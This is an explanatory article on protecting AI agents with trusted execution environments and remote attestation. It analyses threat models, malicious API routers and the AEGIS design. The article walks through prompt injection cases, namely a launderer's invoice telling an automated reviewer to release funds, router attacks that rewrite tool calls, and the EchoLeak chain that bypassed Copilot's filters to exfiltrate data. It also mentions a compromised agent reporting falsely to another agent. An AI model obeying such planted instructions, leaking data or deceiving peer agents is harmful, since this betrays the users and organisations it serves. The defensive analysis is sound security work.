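# Confidential computing for AI agents: threats to perception, planning, memory, action and coordination

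## AI agents and hardware-protected computing

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model works through a task over many steps. The model picks a step, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next one. Confidential computing protects data while a computer is processing it. It depends on processors that can isolate a region of memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's owner. These processors can also give a remote user signed evidence of which program is running inside that region. Confidential computing is relevant to agents because they hold passwords, customer records and months of conversation, and many of them run on rented computers in somebody else's data centre.

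The use of hardware-protected computing for AI agents is a young field. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys it and finds much stronger work on protecting a single exchange with a model than on protecting a whole agent. The paper describes an agent as a system that plans repeatedly, calls outside tools, reads and writes a lasting memory and coordinates with other agents, with little or no human intervention between steps. A chatbot that answers one question and keeps nothing does not fit this description.

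### The agent's loop

An agent that pays a company's suppliers might receive an invoice by email. The software copies the invoice's text into the model's context window, which holds all the text the model can take into account at one time. Forough and colleagues call the layer that takes in such input *perception*. It also receives the user's instructions, retrieved documents, answers from tools and messages from other agents, all of which go into the same window.

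The model then decides to look up the purchase order, compare the two amounts and pay if they agree. This is *planning*, and it can produce a sequence of tool calls, program code or a smaller task for another agent. The valuable things in this layer are the model's weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model) and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the agent).

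The agent also needs *memory* to check the invoice. The context window is the shortest-lived kind. Agents often also have a vector store, a database that finds passages by similarity of meaning, so they can fetch last year's contract with the supplier without anyone naming the file. Some also keep records of earlier sessions. Forough and colleagues count the model's weights as memory too, along with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train on a company's own material.

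*Action* is the payment itself. The agent calls the bank's programming interface and presents a credential, typically a token that works for anyone who holds it. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024 and OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have since adopted.

If the invoice raises a tax question, the agent may pass it to a specialist agent at an accounting firm, which is called *coordination*. Agents use the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) to describe themselves and delegate tasks across company boundaries. The specialist agent's answer, like the bank's receipt, comes back as text in the context window, and the loop starts over.

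The five layers rarely map one-to-one onto the machines an agent runs on. Perception and planning may share a server while the model's arithmetic runs on a graphics processor (GPU), the vector store is a separate cloud service, and the bank and the accounting firm have their own computers. Forough and colleagues stress that protecting one component does not automatically protect neighbouring ones. For example, a company that shields its model from the cloud provider may still keep the agent's entire long-term memory in a database that the provider can read.

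### Data in use

Encryption has long protected data at rest on a disk and in transit over a network, but neither kind protects data while a program is using it. A processor can ordinarily compare two invoice amounts only after they are decrypted, so the software decrypts what it needs and leaves it in main memory until the work is done, which can be all day for a busy agent.

On a rented machine, someone else controls that memory. Cloud companies divide one physical computer among many customers with a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the customers' virtual machines and can normally read all of their memory. An *infrastructure operator* is whoever controls the hypervisor and the host, whether the cloud company, a dishonest employee, or an intruder. The operator can read and alter the supplier agent's bank token, prompts and model weights. Filters against malicious prompts and sandboxes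 for tool calls can't prevent this, because they are software running above the hypervisor.

Some cryptographic methods protect data during computation without special hardware. Fully homomorphic encryption computes directly on encrypted data, and secure multi-party computation splits the data among several parties so that none of them holds all of it. Forough and colleagues put the overhead of these methods at two to four orders of magnitude. A two-second reply would then take between three minutes and five and a half hours, which is too slow for interactive work with large models.

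A trusted execution environment (TEE) relies on the processor for protection instead, with far less overhead. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes the basic mechanism, in which an encryption engine encrypts data on the way to memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. The keys stay in the hardware, so a hypervisor that copies the memory gets ciphertext. Encryption alone would still let the operator overwrite a page with rubbish or restore an old version of it, so TEEs also restrict who can write to which parts of memory. AMD's version keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page, and the processor blocks the host from writing to a page that belongs to a protected guest.

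The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, defines a TEE as an environment that provides some assurance of three properties: outsiders cannot read the data, alter the data or alter the code. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody has settled whether "hardware-based" includes firmware, which is a form of software. The paper accepts as a TEE any environment that provides the three properties with help from the hardware.

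In this threat model, a trusted execution environment (TEE) should protect against an attacker who controls the bootloader, firmware, hypervisor and operating system. It gives no protection if the program inside has an exploitable bug, or if the operator switches the machine off. The model also excludes attacks on the hardware itself. This is a large exclusion because researchers have found hardware attacks on the first version of Intel's SGX that Intel can mitigate but cannot patch.

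### Remote attestation

Customers need a way to check that their agent is running in a TEE, because an operator could start it in an ordinary virtual machine, call it confidential and read everything. Remote attestation provides this check. The chip produces a signed statement of what is running, and a *verifier*, a program that the customer controls or trusts, checks the statement before releasing any secrets. In the supplier example, the verifier might be a key server in the company's own office, and the secret is the bank token.

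1. The host loads the agent's software into a new TEE, and the hardware computes a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration as they go in. This hash is the *measurement*, M. Changing a single byte of that software gives a different M.
2. The verifier sends a *nonce*, N, which is a random number that it has never used before.
3. The software inside the TEE generates a pair of keys for an encrypted channel. The private key stays inside. The software hashes the nonce together with the public key, K, and passes the result to the hardware.
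4. The hardware signs the measurement and that hash together, so that the report amounts to Sign(M, H(N, K)). A chain of certificates links the signing key to the chip maker.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the firmware version, and compares M with the value it expects for the approved release of the software. It also recomputes H(N, K) from the nonce it sent and the public key that the other end of the connection is using.
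6. If everything agrees, the verifier sends the bank token over the encrypted channel. Only the software inside the TEE has the private key for that channel.

The secret in the last step can also be the key that decrypts a disk, a set of model weights or the agent's stored memory. In each case, the data stay encrypted in transit and in storage, and only software that has passed the check receives the key.

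If the verifier leaves out the nonce, a report never expires, and the operator can record one and replay it. If the report carries a channel key, the operator also needs the matching private key. But if that key ever leaks, the operator can present the old report and collect every secret that the verifier releases, even long after the original TEE has shut down. With a nonce, the old report fails at step 5 because its hash contains the wrong nonce.

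Leaving the channel key out of the report causes a different failure, which a fresh nonce does not prevent. The operator sets up a genuine TEE running the approved software and an ordinary computer that answers the verifier's connection. The ordinary computer forwards the nonce to the TEE and returns the TEE's valid report to the verifier. The signature, measurement and nonce all pass because the report accurately describes the TEE, but the verifier then sends the bank token to the ordinary computer. If the hardware also signs K, the ordinary computer cannot complete the channel because it lacks the matching private key.

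The source of the signature on an attestation report depends on the manufacturer. On AMD's SEV-SNP, according to *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026), a security coprocessor on each chip signs the report with a key unique to that chip, and the certificate chain ends at AMD. Intel's TDX bootstraps its attestation with the company's older SGX technology, according to *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026), so a customer who relies on evidence from TDX also relies on SGX.

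A matching measurement establishes which software started, but not whether that software is any good. Forough and colleagues observe that a model poisoned during training will still attest correctly and then run faithfully inside the TEE. M covers files that the software loads later, including model weights, only if the measured code checks their hashes. The measurement is also taken at launch, while an agent's behavior depends heavily on what it has read since. If a forged invoice leads the supplier agent to pay the wrong account, its M does not change.

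### Six platforms

Chip designers have drawn the protected boundary in several places. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which appeared in 2015, encloses part of a single program and leaves everything else outside, including the operating system. This keeps the trusted computing base (TCB) small. The TCB is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold. But developers have to split their programs in two and identify every sensitive variable, and the host can read any variable they miss because it sits in ordinary memory.

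Early SGX also had little protected memory. Michaud and colleagues put it at about 128 megabytes, shared by all the enclaves (the SGX term for protected programs) on a machine. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, needs about 140 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much. A second version of SGX made memory more flexible. In 2022 Intel announced that it would drop SGX from its personal processors, starting with the 11th generation, and keep it on Xeon server chips.

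Later designs enclose a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) all work this way. An agent can run in a CVM unmodified, along with its operating system, libraries and tool connectors, all of which become part of the TCB. The hardware does little to protect these components from each other. An attacker who takes over the guest operating system through a badly written tool connector can reach the bank token.

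Arm's older TrustZone, common in phones and embedded systems, splits a device into a normal world and a secure world. Nvidia's confidential GPUs protect the GPU's own memory and encrypt its traffic with the CPU. This matters because a large model's weights and working data are on the GPU most of the time. These GPUs also need a trusted CPU environment, usually a CVM.

The table mostly follows the comparison by Forough and colleagues. It also uses *Secure User-friendly Blockchain Modular Wallet Design Using Android & OP-TEE* (2025) for the contents of the TCB on SGX, TrustZone and AMD's technology. The sizes are relative.

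| Platform | What it isolates | Trusted computing base | GPU memory covered? | Where it suits an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one program | Smallest: the processor and the enclosed code, with no operating system | No | Small, valuable parts such as credentials, keys and prompt handling |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | Large: the guest operating system, all software on it, and Intel's TDX module | Only in combination with a confidential GPU | Complete agent services in the cloud |
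| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | Large: the guest operating system, all software on it, and AMD's security coprocessor | Only in combination with a confidential GPU | Complete agent services in the cloud; awkward for agents that share memory on one host |
| Arm TrustZone | One secure world per device | Fairly large: a secure operating system and its trusted applications | No | Phones, cars and clinical devices running small models |
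| Arm CCA | A whole virtual machine, called a realm | Large: the guest operating system, all software on it, and a realm manager; the hypervisor stays outside | Not by itself; research prototypes extend realms to accelerators | Newer Arm servers and edge devices, including agents that share memory |
| Nvidia confidential GPU | GPU memory and execution | The GPU and its firmware, plus the CPU environment that controls it | Yes | Large models in data centres |

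An agent built on a large model will normally need two of the technologies in this table. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) reports that the usual pairing in mid-2026, at least among companies that rent out machines through decentralised compute networks, was a TDX-capable Xeon with an Nvidia Hopper or Blackwell GPU. A developer may also want a third boundary, a small enclave that keeps the credentials separate from the CVM running everything else. Each added boundary brings another attestation report to check.

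In a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders by the market research firm IDC, which Forough and colleagues cite, 75% of organisations were adopting confidential computing, but only 18% had it in production and the other 57% were piloting or testing it.

### The hardware of late 2026

Intel's current server chip is the Xeon 6. When Microsoft (2026) and Intel announced a long-term supply agreement on 18 November, they still described the Xeon 6's successor, Diamond Rapids, as next generation. The announcement also covers using TDX to encrypt a confidential virtual machine's memory and processor registers while it moves between hosts. Cloud companies routinely move virtual machines, so a long-running agent may well change hosts mid-task.

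AMD has offered SEV-SNP since the third generation of its EPYC server chips, and it presented the sixth, the EPYC 9006 series, in July 2026. AMD's *The Agentic Era Runs on a CPU Foundation* (2026) describes Trusted I/O, a feature that extends the protected domain from the CPU to GPUs, network cards and storage devices that support a common standard for joining it. TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip* reported a target of late 2026 for the 256-core model and some time in 2027 for the full range, so most SEV-SNP machines that customers can rent today use older chips.

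The availability of Arm CCA is the hardest to establish. No production cloud offered it at the start of 2026, according to *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia*. Microsoft had already announced in November 2025 that its own Arm processor, the Cobalt 200, implements CCA. Nori (2026) reported for Arm, in *How Arm Neoverse CSS-based Microsoft Cobalt 200 virtual machines accelerate cloud*, that virtual machines on that processor became available a year later. Support in the chip does not mean that customers can rent a confidential virtual machine, and the range Microsoft previewed in June 2026 had general-purpose, memory-heavy and storage-heavy types but no confidential type.

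NVIDIA has moved furthest beyond the hardware studied in the research literature. Forough and colleagues use the H100 as their reference GPU, which belongs to the Hopper generation. Blackwell followed, also with confidential computing, and Rubin is the newest generation. NVIDIA calls Rubin's protection its third generation of confidential computing and the first TEE to span a whole rack. That rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and NVIDIA lists it as in full production. A TEE of that size could contain a model too large for any single GPU, together with the CPUs that run the agent. Most published performance figures for confidential inference come from the H100 and may not apply to a machine of this size.

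## Who can attack an agent, and what hardware can guarantee

Suppose a bank runs a compliance agent that looks for money laundering. The agent reads transaction records and the mail that customers and branch staff send about unusual payments. It holds a credential for the bank's payments system, which lets it freeze a suspicious transfer or release one it has cleared. It remembers past cases, so it can find the old file when a company it once investigated turns up under a new name. When a case needs court records or company registers, it delegates the search to a second agent run by an outside firm. The compliance agent runs on a machine the bank rents from a cloud provider.

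A launderer could try to deceive this agent, spy on it from a neighbouring virtual machine, bribe someone at the cloud provider or break into the search firm. These routes correspond to the four classes of adversary that Forough and colleagues distinguish, in their May 2026 survey, by what the attacker controls.

### Four adversaries

The **external attacker** controls no privileged software. This attacker can only watch the agent's behavior from outside and put text where the agent will read it. For example, a launderer whose transfer is frozen sends the bank an invoice with a line telling any automated reviewer that the compliance office has already cleared the account. If the model obeys this prompt injection, the agent releases the money with its own valid credential. A TEE would not prevent this, because it would only stop the cloud provider from reading the invoice.

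The **compromised co-tenant** controls another workload in the same cloud environment but has no access to the hypervisor. The launderer might rent virtual machines until one runs on the same computer as the agent, then measure delays in the shared caches and memory bus to infer some of what the agent is doing. Forough and colleagues cite a more direct leak, LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability that let one customer reconstruct another's conversation with a model from data left in shared GPU memory. TEEs block direct reads of memory but only partly protect against inferences from timing.

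The **malicious infrastructure operator** controls the hypervisor, the cloud's management software and the configuration of the physical machines. If the agent runs in an ordinary virtual machine, a bribed administrator can copy its memory, find the payments credential and use it from another computer, and the payments system will accept it. The administrator can also change the agent's data, for example by raising the amount above which the agent reports a transfer. Confidential computing is designed mainly to stop this attacker.

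Intruders already use this position to steal credentials. *Malware Analysis Report BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), published by the American agencies CISA and NSA and Canada's Cyber Centre, describes Chinese state-sponsored hackers targeting VMware vSphere, a widely used system for running virtual machines. Once they control its management console, they can steal cloned snapshots of virtual machines and extract credentials from them. The report is about ordinary servers, but a snapshot of the compliance agent would be at least as useful to a thief. Encrypting memory would only partly protect the agent, because a snapshot can include the disk. The bank would also have to encrypt the disk and release the key only after attestation.

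The **compromised agent** is already a participant in the workflow. Suppose someone takes over the search firm's agent, and it falsely reports that it found no link between a customer and a sanctioned company. The report arrives from the expected sender over an encrypted channel. If the two agents share a memory, the search agent can also add an invented past case to it. Attestation would detect that the search firm's program had been replaced, but not that the approved program was repeating a lie it had read on a web page.

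Forough and colleagues present these classes in order of increasing strength, but their ranking of the strongest classes is doubtful. A compromised search agent cannot read the host's memory, so in that respect it is weaker than the cloud administrator. One person can also hold several positions at once. For example, if the bank keeps its past cases in an unprotected database, the administrator can use an external attacker's technique by planting a forged case there and waiting for the agent to retrieve it.

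### Nine security goals

Forough and colleagues name nine properties a secure agent should have. The last column of the table gives their assessment of how far confidential computing provides each one when the infrastructure operator is the attacker.

| Goal | What it requires | Main layer | Coverage against the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input confidentiality | Outsiders cannot read prompts, retrieved documents or tool inputs | Perception | Direct, inside the TEE |
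| Model confidentiality | Outsiders cannot read the weights, adapters or system prompt | Planning | Direct, inside the TEE |
| Execution integrity | The measured code runs without alteration | Planning | Direct |
| Memory confidentiality | Outsiders cannot read the agent's context, caches or stored history | Memory | Direct, inside the TEE |
| Tool-call integrity | The tool receives the call the agent made, and the agent receives the tool's real answer | Action | Partial |
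| Message authenticity | A message comes from its stated sender, and nobody changed it on the way | Coordination | Partial |
| Provenance | A verifiable record shows which components produced or influenced a result | Coordination | Partial |
| Freshness | Data, messages and attestation reports are current, not old copies replayed | Coordination | Partial |
| Side-channel resistance | Timing, memory-access patterns and traffic reveal nothing useful | All | Partial |

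Tool calls and messages cross the TEE boundary, so protecting them requires additional protocols built on attestation. This is the reason for most of the partial ratings.

None of the nine goals concerns whether an agent's decisions are right, so an agent could meet them all and still clear a money launderer. The list also omits availability, since the operator can always switch the machine off. It is harder to explain why the list has no separate goal for memory integrity, because for a compliance agent, an altered case file could do more harm than a leaked one. Execution integrity covers changes inside the running TEE, and freshness covers old copies, but neither clearly covers someone editing a case file in an outside database.

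### How agents differ from ordinary cloud services

Forough and colleagues argue that existing threat models for cloud services are not enough for AI agents. They compare agents with microservices, the small single-purpose programs that make up many cloud applications, and find four differences.

**Data can steer control.** Programmers decide in advance what a microservice can do, and its input only selects among the paths they wrote. In an agent, a model picks the next step from whatever text it has been given. Mostafavi (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, writes this choice as

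aₜ ~ P(aₜ | Hₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁; θ)

Here aₜ is the action at step t, Hₜ₋₁ is the history so far, oₜ₋₁ is the latest observation and θ is the model's weights. The bank's instructions are in the history and the launderer's invoice is the observation. The action's probability depends on both, and nothing in the formula marks the instructions as commands and the invoice as only evidence.

Forough and colleagues overstate the contrast with ordinary software, since attackers have long slipped database commands into web forms. But programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately so that it never executes the text. A language model has no equally reliable way to separate commands from other text, although the software around it can restore some of the separation. In *SoK*, Dehghantanha (2026) treats the model as an untrusted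 code generator whose output other software must validate before anything runs. The bank could apply this by having a fixed rule check every request to release a payment.

**Authorization is expressed in language.** When one microservice calls another, it presents a credential that covers particular operations, and the receiver checks it. By contrast, the compliance agent's rule that large payments need a second approval might exist only as a sentence in its system prompt. An attacker who gets the model to ignore that sentence can bypass the rule without defeating any authentication.

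The payments system still checks the credential, so an attacker who persuades the agent can do only what the credential allows. If the credential lets the agent freeze payments but not release them, no invoice can make it release money. Developers can therefore narrow this difference, though an agent with very narrow credentials is less useful. Narrow credentials are also not enough on their own, because individually permitted operations can combine into something nobody authorised, as *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) points out. For example, the compliance agent is allowed to read a customer's file and to send email, but it must not email the file to the customer under investigation.

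**State accumulates.** Forough and colleagues describe microservices as largely stateless, or as having a small set of well-defined states, while an agent's histories, vector stores and adapters keep growing. As stated, this is the least convincing of the differences, because microservices keep their data in databases that can also be large, old and sensitive. The form of an agent's memory is more distinctive than its size. A bank can attach an access rule to a database record and later delete the record, but doing either is much harder for a single case in an adapter trained on hundreds.

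An agent's memory also influences its later actions. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) describes a malicious document that corrupts an agent's memory during a routine search and changes the agent's behavior in an unrelated session weeks later. Chu reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions, so there is little evidence on how well any defense stops them.

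**Delegation does not preserve intent.** The compliance agent sends the search agent a sentence asking for court records about one company. The search agent may paraphrase the request for a third agent, which may look up the wrong company or, after a prompt injection, upload the case file somewhere. According to Forough and colleagues, no standard mechanism proves that the final action stayed within what the user originally authorised. Attestation can identify the software at each step, but approved software can still change a request's meaning.

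Ordinary services don't transmit intent either, since a credential records what a service may do but not why. They don't need to, because programmers decide the purpose of each call in advance, whereas agents decide it as they work. A narrow credential for the search agent would limit the damage from a garbled request, but the bank might never detect that the request had changed.

Of these differences, only accumulated state directly strengthens the case for hardware protection. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035*, its answer to questions from the US standards agency, warns that a malicious host could scrape an agent's long-running context from memory. Steering by data, authorization in language and lost intent are problems of meaning, and the bank would face them even on a machine it trusted completely.

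### The argument against software-only defence

The case for confidential computing therefore rests mainly on who controls the host. It has four steps.

1. Every software defence is itself a program. The filter that screens the compliance agent's mail, the sandbox around its tools and the log of its actions all consist of instructions and data in a computer's memory.
2. Whoever controls the host can read and alter ordinary memory.
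3. The operator can therefore disable the filter, take the credential or rewrite the log. A second program that watches the first has the same weakness if it runs on the same host.
4. A protection can withstand the operator only if the operator's software cannot override it. Something below the hypervisor must enforce it, and on a rented machine that is the processor.

Therefore, only a boundary below the layers the operator controls can stop the operator from reading or altering a running agent. Bursell (2026) makes the same argument in *Protecting Agentic AI Workloads with Confidential Computing*, a paper for the Confidential Computing Consortium, whose members include companies that sell the technology. The argument is sound but needs some qualifications.

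The conclusion holds only for agents that must run at a practical speed. Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation can also keep data from an operator, but they are too slow for interactive work.

The argument also applies only to defences that run on the same host as what they protect. The bank's payments system runs on a computer that the cloud provider does not control, so it can still refuse any transfer above a set amount. This limits what a thief can do with the agent's credential, but it does not prevent the theft or keep the case files private.

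The bank could instead run the agent on its own machines. The cloud provider could then no longer attack the agent, but the bank's administrators could, as could anyone who broke into the bank's hypervisor. Many organisations run vSphere, which the BRICKSTORM hackers targeted, in their own data centres.

Finally, a hardware boundary still requires trust. A bank that no longer has to trust its cloud provider's administrators with its data must trust the chip maker instead. The bank also loses some ability to monitor its own agent. The Confidential Computing Consortium acknowledges that many monitoring tools inspect a program's memory from outside, which a TEE prevents.

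Software defences are still necessary inside the TEE. If the bank moves its mail filter there, the operator can no longer disable it, but the filter will miss as many malicious messages as before.

The processor enforces its boundary with memory addresses, keys and hashes, none of which reflect what a text means. Attestation and an encrypted channel can assure the bank that the launderer's invoice reached the approved software unaltered and that no administrator read it on the way, but not that its contents are true. If the agent believes the invoice, the TEE will carry out the resulting payment. The protection also ends when data leave the TEE, so the TEE cannot recall a case file that the agent has emailed to the wrong person.

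Many publicly known attacks on agents are ones that hardware does not stop. OWASP (2025), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for software developers, links its list of the ten main risks for agents to real incidents, including cases where hidden prompts made assistants leak data silently and where agents used legitimate tools to cause damage. These incidents are a biased measure of how often each adversary attacks, because victims tend to notice a stolen file or a deleted database, while an operator who copies a virtual machine's memory may leave nothing for them to find.

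### Four trust assumptions

The hardware's guarantees hold only under certain conditions. Forough and colleagues state four, which they call conventional in research on TEEs.

1. **The hardware works as specified.** This includes the isolation, the measurement and the signing of attestation reports. Researchers have broken it on real chips.
2. **The measured code is the code that the bank means to trust.** Attestation would not catch a backdoor that someone hid in the mail connector before the bank approved the release.
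3. **Standard cryptography holds.** Attackers cannot forge signatures or break the encryption on the agent's channels.
4. **The verifier does its job.** It checks the attestation result, its freshness and the bank's policy before it releases a secret or accepts a delegated result.

The bank has the most influence over the choice of code and the verifier, and it can easily make mistakes with either. The Confidential Computing Consortium says that protocols combining attestation with TLS, the standard encryption for internet connections, vary significantly in quality, and that some have known replay and relay weaknesses. A bank that chose a weak protocol could send its payments credential to an impostor even if every chip worked correctly.

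Forough and colleagues assume the operator controls the configuration of the physical machines, but they treat invasive physical attacks as a remaining risk that confidential computing does not solve. The operator's own technicians are best placed to carry out such attacks. The compliance agent is therefore much better protected against an administrator who attacks through software than against a technician with a probe and a few hours alone with the server.

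### What other threat models cover

Most threat models for agents start from malicious content and omit the host's operator. Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and sorted the threats into 32 families. For each family, they record which part of the agent it affects, which boundary it crosses, which security property it violates and in which kinds of agent system researchers have tested it. The infrastructure threats they list are resource exhaustion, sandbox escape, and theft of credentials or accounts. None of the 32 families describes an operator who reads or alters an agent through the system it runs on.

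A sandbox protects the host from code that the agent runs, while a TEE protects the agent from the host. But an attacker who escapes one agent's sandbox and gains control of the host can then attack every other agent on that machine from the operator's position.

Other threat models from 2026 have a similar gap. Dehghantanha lists five adversaries: external attackers, providers of malicious content, supply-chain attackers, insiders and compromised services. He treats the tool sandbox and the secrets store as trusted. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) includes a malicious tenant who tries to break out of an isolated environment, but it assumes that no attacker can compromise the trusted computing base. An engineer working only from these threat models would have little reason to consider confidential computing.

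These models also cover problems that Forough and colleagues treat lightly. Baek and colleagues list separate properties for the integrity of an agent's goals, stored knowledge and actions, although they have only one category for confidentiality, compared with Forough and colleagues' three. A forged case in the compliance agent's memory clearly violates the integrity of stored knowledge, but it doesn't obviously fit any of Forough and colleagues' nine goals.

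The threat models also differ on dishonest developers. Dehghantanha includes an insider who can plant instructions in the system prompt or weaken a safeguard. Forough and colleagues include no such adversary because they assume that the measured code deserves trust, an assumption this attack would violate. A bank has at least as much reason to worry about its own developers as about a cloud administrator, and a TEE would hide a developer's backdoor from the cloud provider as effectively as it hides the case files.

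## Perception: protecting what the agent reads

An attacker can exploit an agent's input by reading it, as when a cloud administrator copies the compliance agent's prompts, or by planting instructions in it, as when the launderer sends a doctored invoice. Confidential computing helps mainly against attackers who read the input.

### The path of a prompt

Suppose a compliance officer asks the bank's agent whether a frozen transfer is safe to release. The agent adds the customer's file and some recent mail to the question and sends everything to a commercial model. TLS encrypts the prompt in transit, but the computer at the end of each connection decrypts it, so the prompt exists in plaintext in at least five places.

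| Place | What happens there | Who could read the prompt | What would stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer's laptop | The officer types the question and reads the answer | Anyone who controls the laptop | Ordinary device security |
| The agent's rented machine | The agent adds files and mail to the question | The cloud provider's administrators | A confidential virtual machine |
| An API router, if the bank uses one | The router picks a model provider and forwards the prompt | The router's operator | An attested router |
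| The model provider's servers | Software splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that models work on | The provider and whoever hosts its servers | A TEE that the bank can attest |
| The provider's GPUs | The model computes its answer | The provider and whoever hosts its servers | A confidential GPU, attested together with its CPU |

The answer comes back through the same places and is in plaintext at each one. Even inside a TEE, the tokenizer's memory accesses can leak some of the text.

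If the bank puts only its agent in a confidential virtual machine, it protects only the second of these places. When the agent sends its prompts through an ordinary router, the router's operator can read the customer's file, even though the cloud provider cannot.

### API routers

An API router gives an agent a single address and key for many model providers. Developers use routers to manage keys, cut costs and switch to another model when one fails, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most widely used open-source router template has tens of thousands of installations.

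The router ends the agent's TLS connection and opens its own to the provider. Its operator can therefore read and change everything in between, including tool calls and any passwords in the text. Xie and colleagues take four attacks from an earlier study by Liu and colleagues, who found malicious routers in actual use:

- The router rewrites a tool call, so that the agent runs the attacker's command.
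- It replaces the name of a software package with a similar name that belongs to a malicious package.
- It makes such changes only after a trigger, such as a certain keyword or number of requests, so that an auditor's test requests come back clean.
- It changes nothing and copies the credentials that pass through.

Coding agents are especially exposed because they run commands with the developer's authority. Checks on the agent's side cannot reliably catch a rewritten command, because the agent never receives the original to compare it with. Providers could sign their answers, which would reveal rewritten commands but not the copying of credentials.

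### An attested router

Xie and colleagues' design, AEGIS, puts a small part of the router in a TEE. That part terminates the client's TLS connection, forwards the prompt and returns the answer. Login, billing and the choice of provider account stay on the operator's ordinary host.

1. The operator publishes the source code of the protected part, along with its expected measurement, in a public append-only log.
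2. The client, or a coding agent working for the client, reads the code, rebuilds it and confirms that it produces the published measurement.
3. At the start of each session, a small program on the client's machine sends a nonce to the router. It receives an attestation report that contains the measurement, the nonce and a hash of the router's TLS certificate. If any of them is wrong, the program sends nothing.
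4. If they all match, the program sends the prompt. The code in the TEE asks the host which account to use, and the host replies with a provider's name and a credential. The provider's address comes from a list inside the measured code, so the host cannot redirect the prompt to a computer of its own.
5. The code in the TEE passes the prompt and the answer along byte for byte. It reports only usage data to the host, such as token counts and response times.

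Earlier attested gateways let the client check the attestation evidence only after sending the prompt, which was too late to keep it secret. They also converted requests inside the TEE, so attestation could show that the approved converter had run, but not that the provider had received exactly what the client wrote.

Xie and colleagues define confidentiality with a guessing game. The host knows two possible prompts that would produce identical visible traffic, the client sends one of them, and the host guesses which. The host's advantage over a coin flip has an upper bound:

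Adv(confidentiality) ≤ Adv(isolation) + Adv(execution) + Adv(attestation) + Adv(client channel) + Adv(provider channel)

Each term on the right is an attacker's advantage in breaking one component: the TEE's isolation, its faithful execution of the code, its attestation signatures, or one of the two encrypted channels. If all five are negligible, the host's advantage is too.

The proof also assumes that the code in the TEE does not leak the prompt to the host. Xie and colleagues support this with tests and code review, and leave a machine-checked proof to future work. They kept the code to 851 lines so that a client can realistically review it. When they planted ten faults in it, the coding agent Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. One of the two Codex missed was a mismatch in a destination address, the kind of fault a dishonest operator would want to hide.

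All four router attacks succeeded against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, of which the TEE accounted for 2, while the model's answer took about a second. The delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request. A megabyte of English text is very roughly 250,000 tokens, so the added delay would be small even for an agent that resends a very long history with every step.

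AEGIS still lets the host observe message sizes and timing, which may be enough to reconstruct parts of a streamed answer. The model provider also receives every prompt in plaintext, and the design assumes that the provider is honest. The prototype runs on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which rely on Amazon's own hypervisor for isolation. This protects the client from a router operator who rents machines from Amazon, but the client still has to trust Amazon.

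### Instructions hidden in data

A router that forwards all data without changing it will also forward malicious instructions. In a *direct* prompt injection, the user types the instruction. In an *indirect* one, the instruction is in something the agent reads while working for an honest user, such as an email, a web page, a code repository or the description of a tool loaded through MCP. Indirect injection is the greater danger for agents because the attacker needs no access to the agent.

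Processors have long been able to separate instructions from data in ordinary programs. Mostafavi gives the example of Data Execution Prevention, which stops a processor from running anything in memory marked as data. This separation fails for language models because the processor treats both the bank's system prompt and the launderer's invoice as data.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a vulnerability that researchers at Aim Security found in January 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's mail and files. The vulnerability let an outsider steal internal data by sending one email, which the employee did not have to open. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public information but does not reproduce it.

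1. **The email enters the mailbox.** Its instructions read like an ordinary request to the human recipient, so Microsoft's injection detector lets it through. It also asks the reader not to mention the email, to keep Copilot from naming it as a source.
2. **The email enters the context window.** The employee later asks Copilot about a project, for example. Copilot's search retrieves the email along with confidential files, and all of this text goes to the model together.
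3. **The secret moves into a web address.** The model follows the email's instructions and writes a link to the attacker's server, with confidential details from the files inside the address. Copilot's filter removes ordinary links from answers, but it misses a format that puts the address on a separate line.
4. **The employee's software requests the address.** The model has written the link as an image, and the program displaying the answer loads images automatically.
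5. **The secret reaches the attacker.** Copilot's display blocks images from unknown sites. The link therefore goes through a Microsoft Teams preview service, which is on the approved list and fetches any address it receives. The attacker reads the secret in the server's log.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the details became public. It rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

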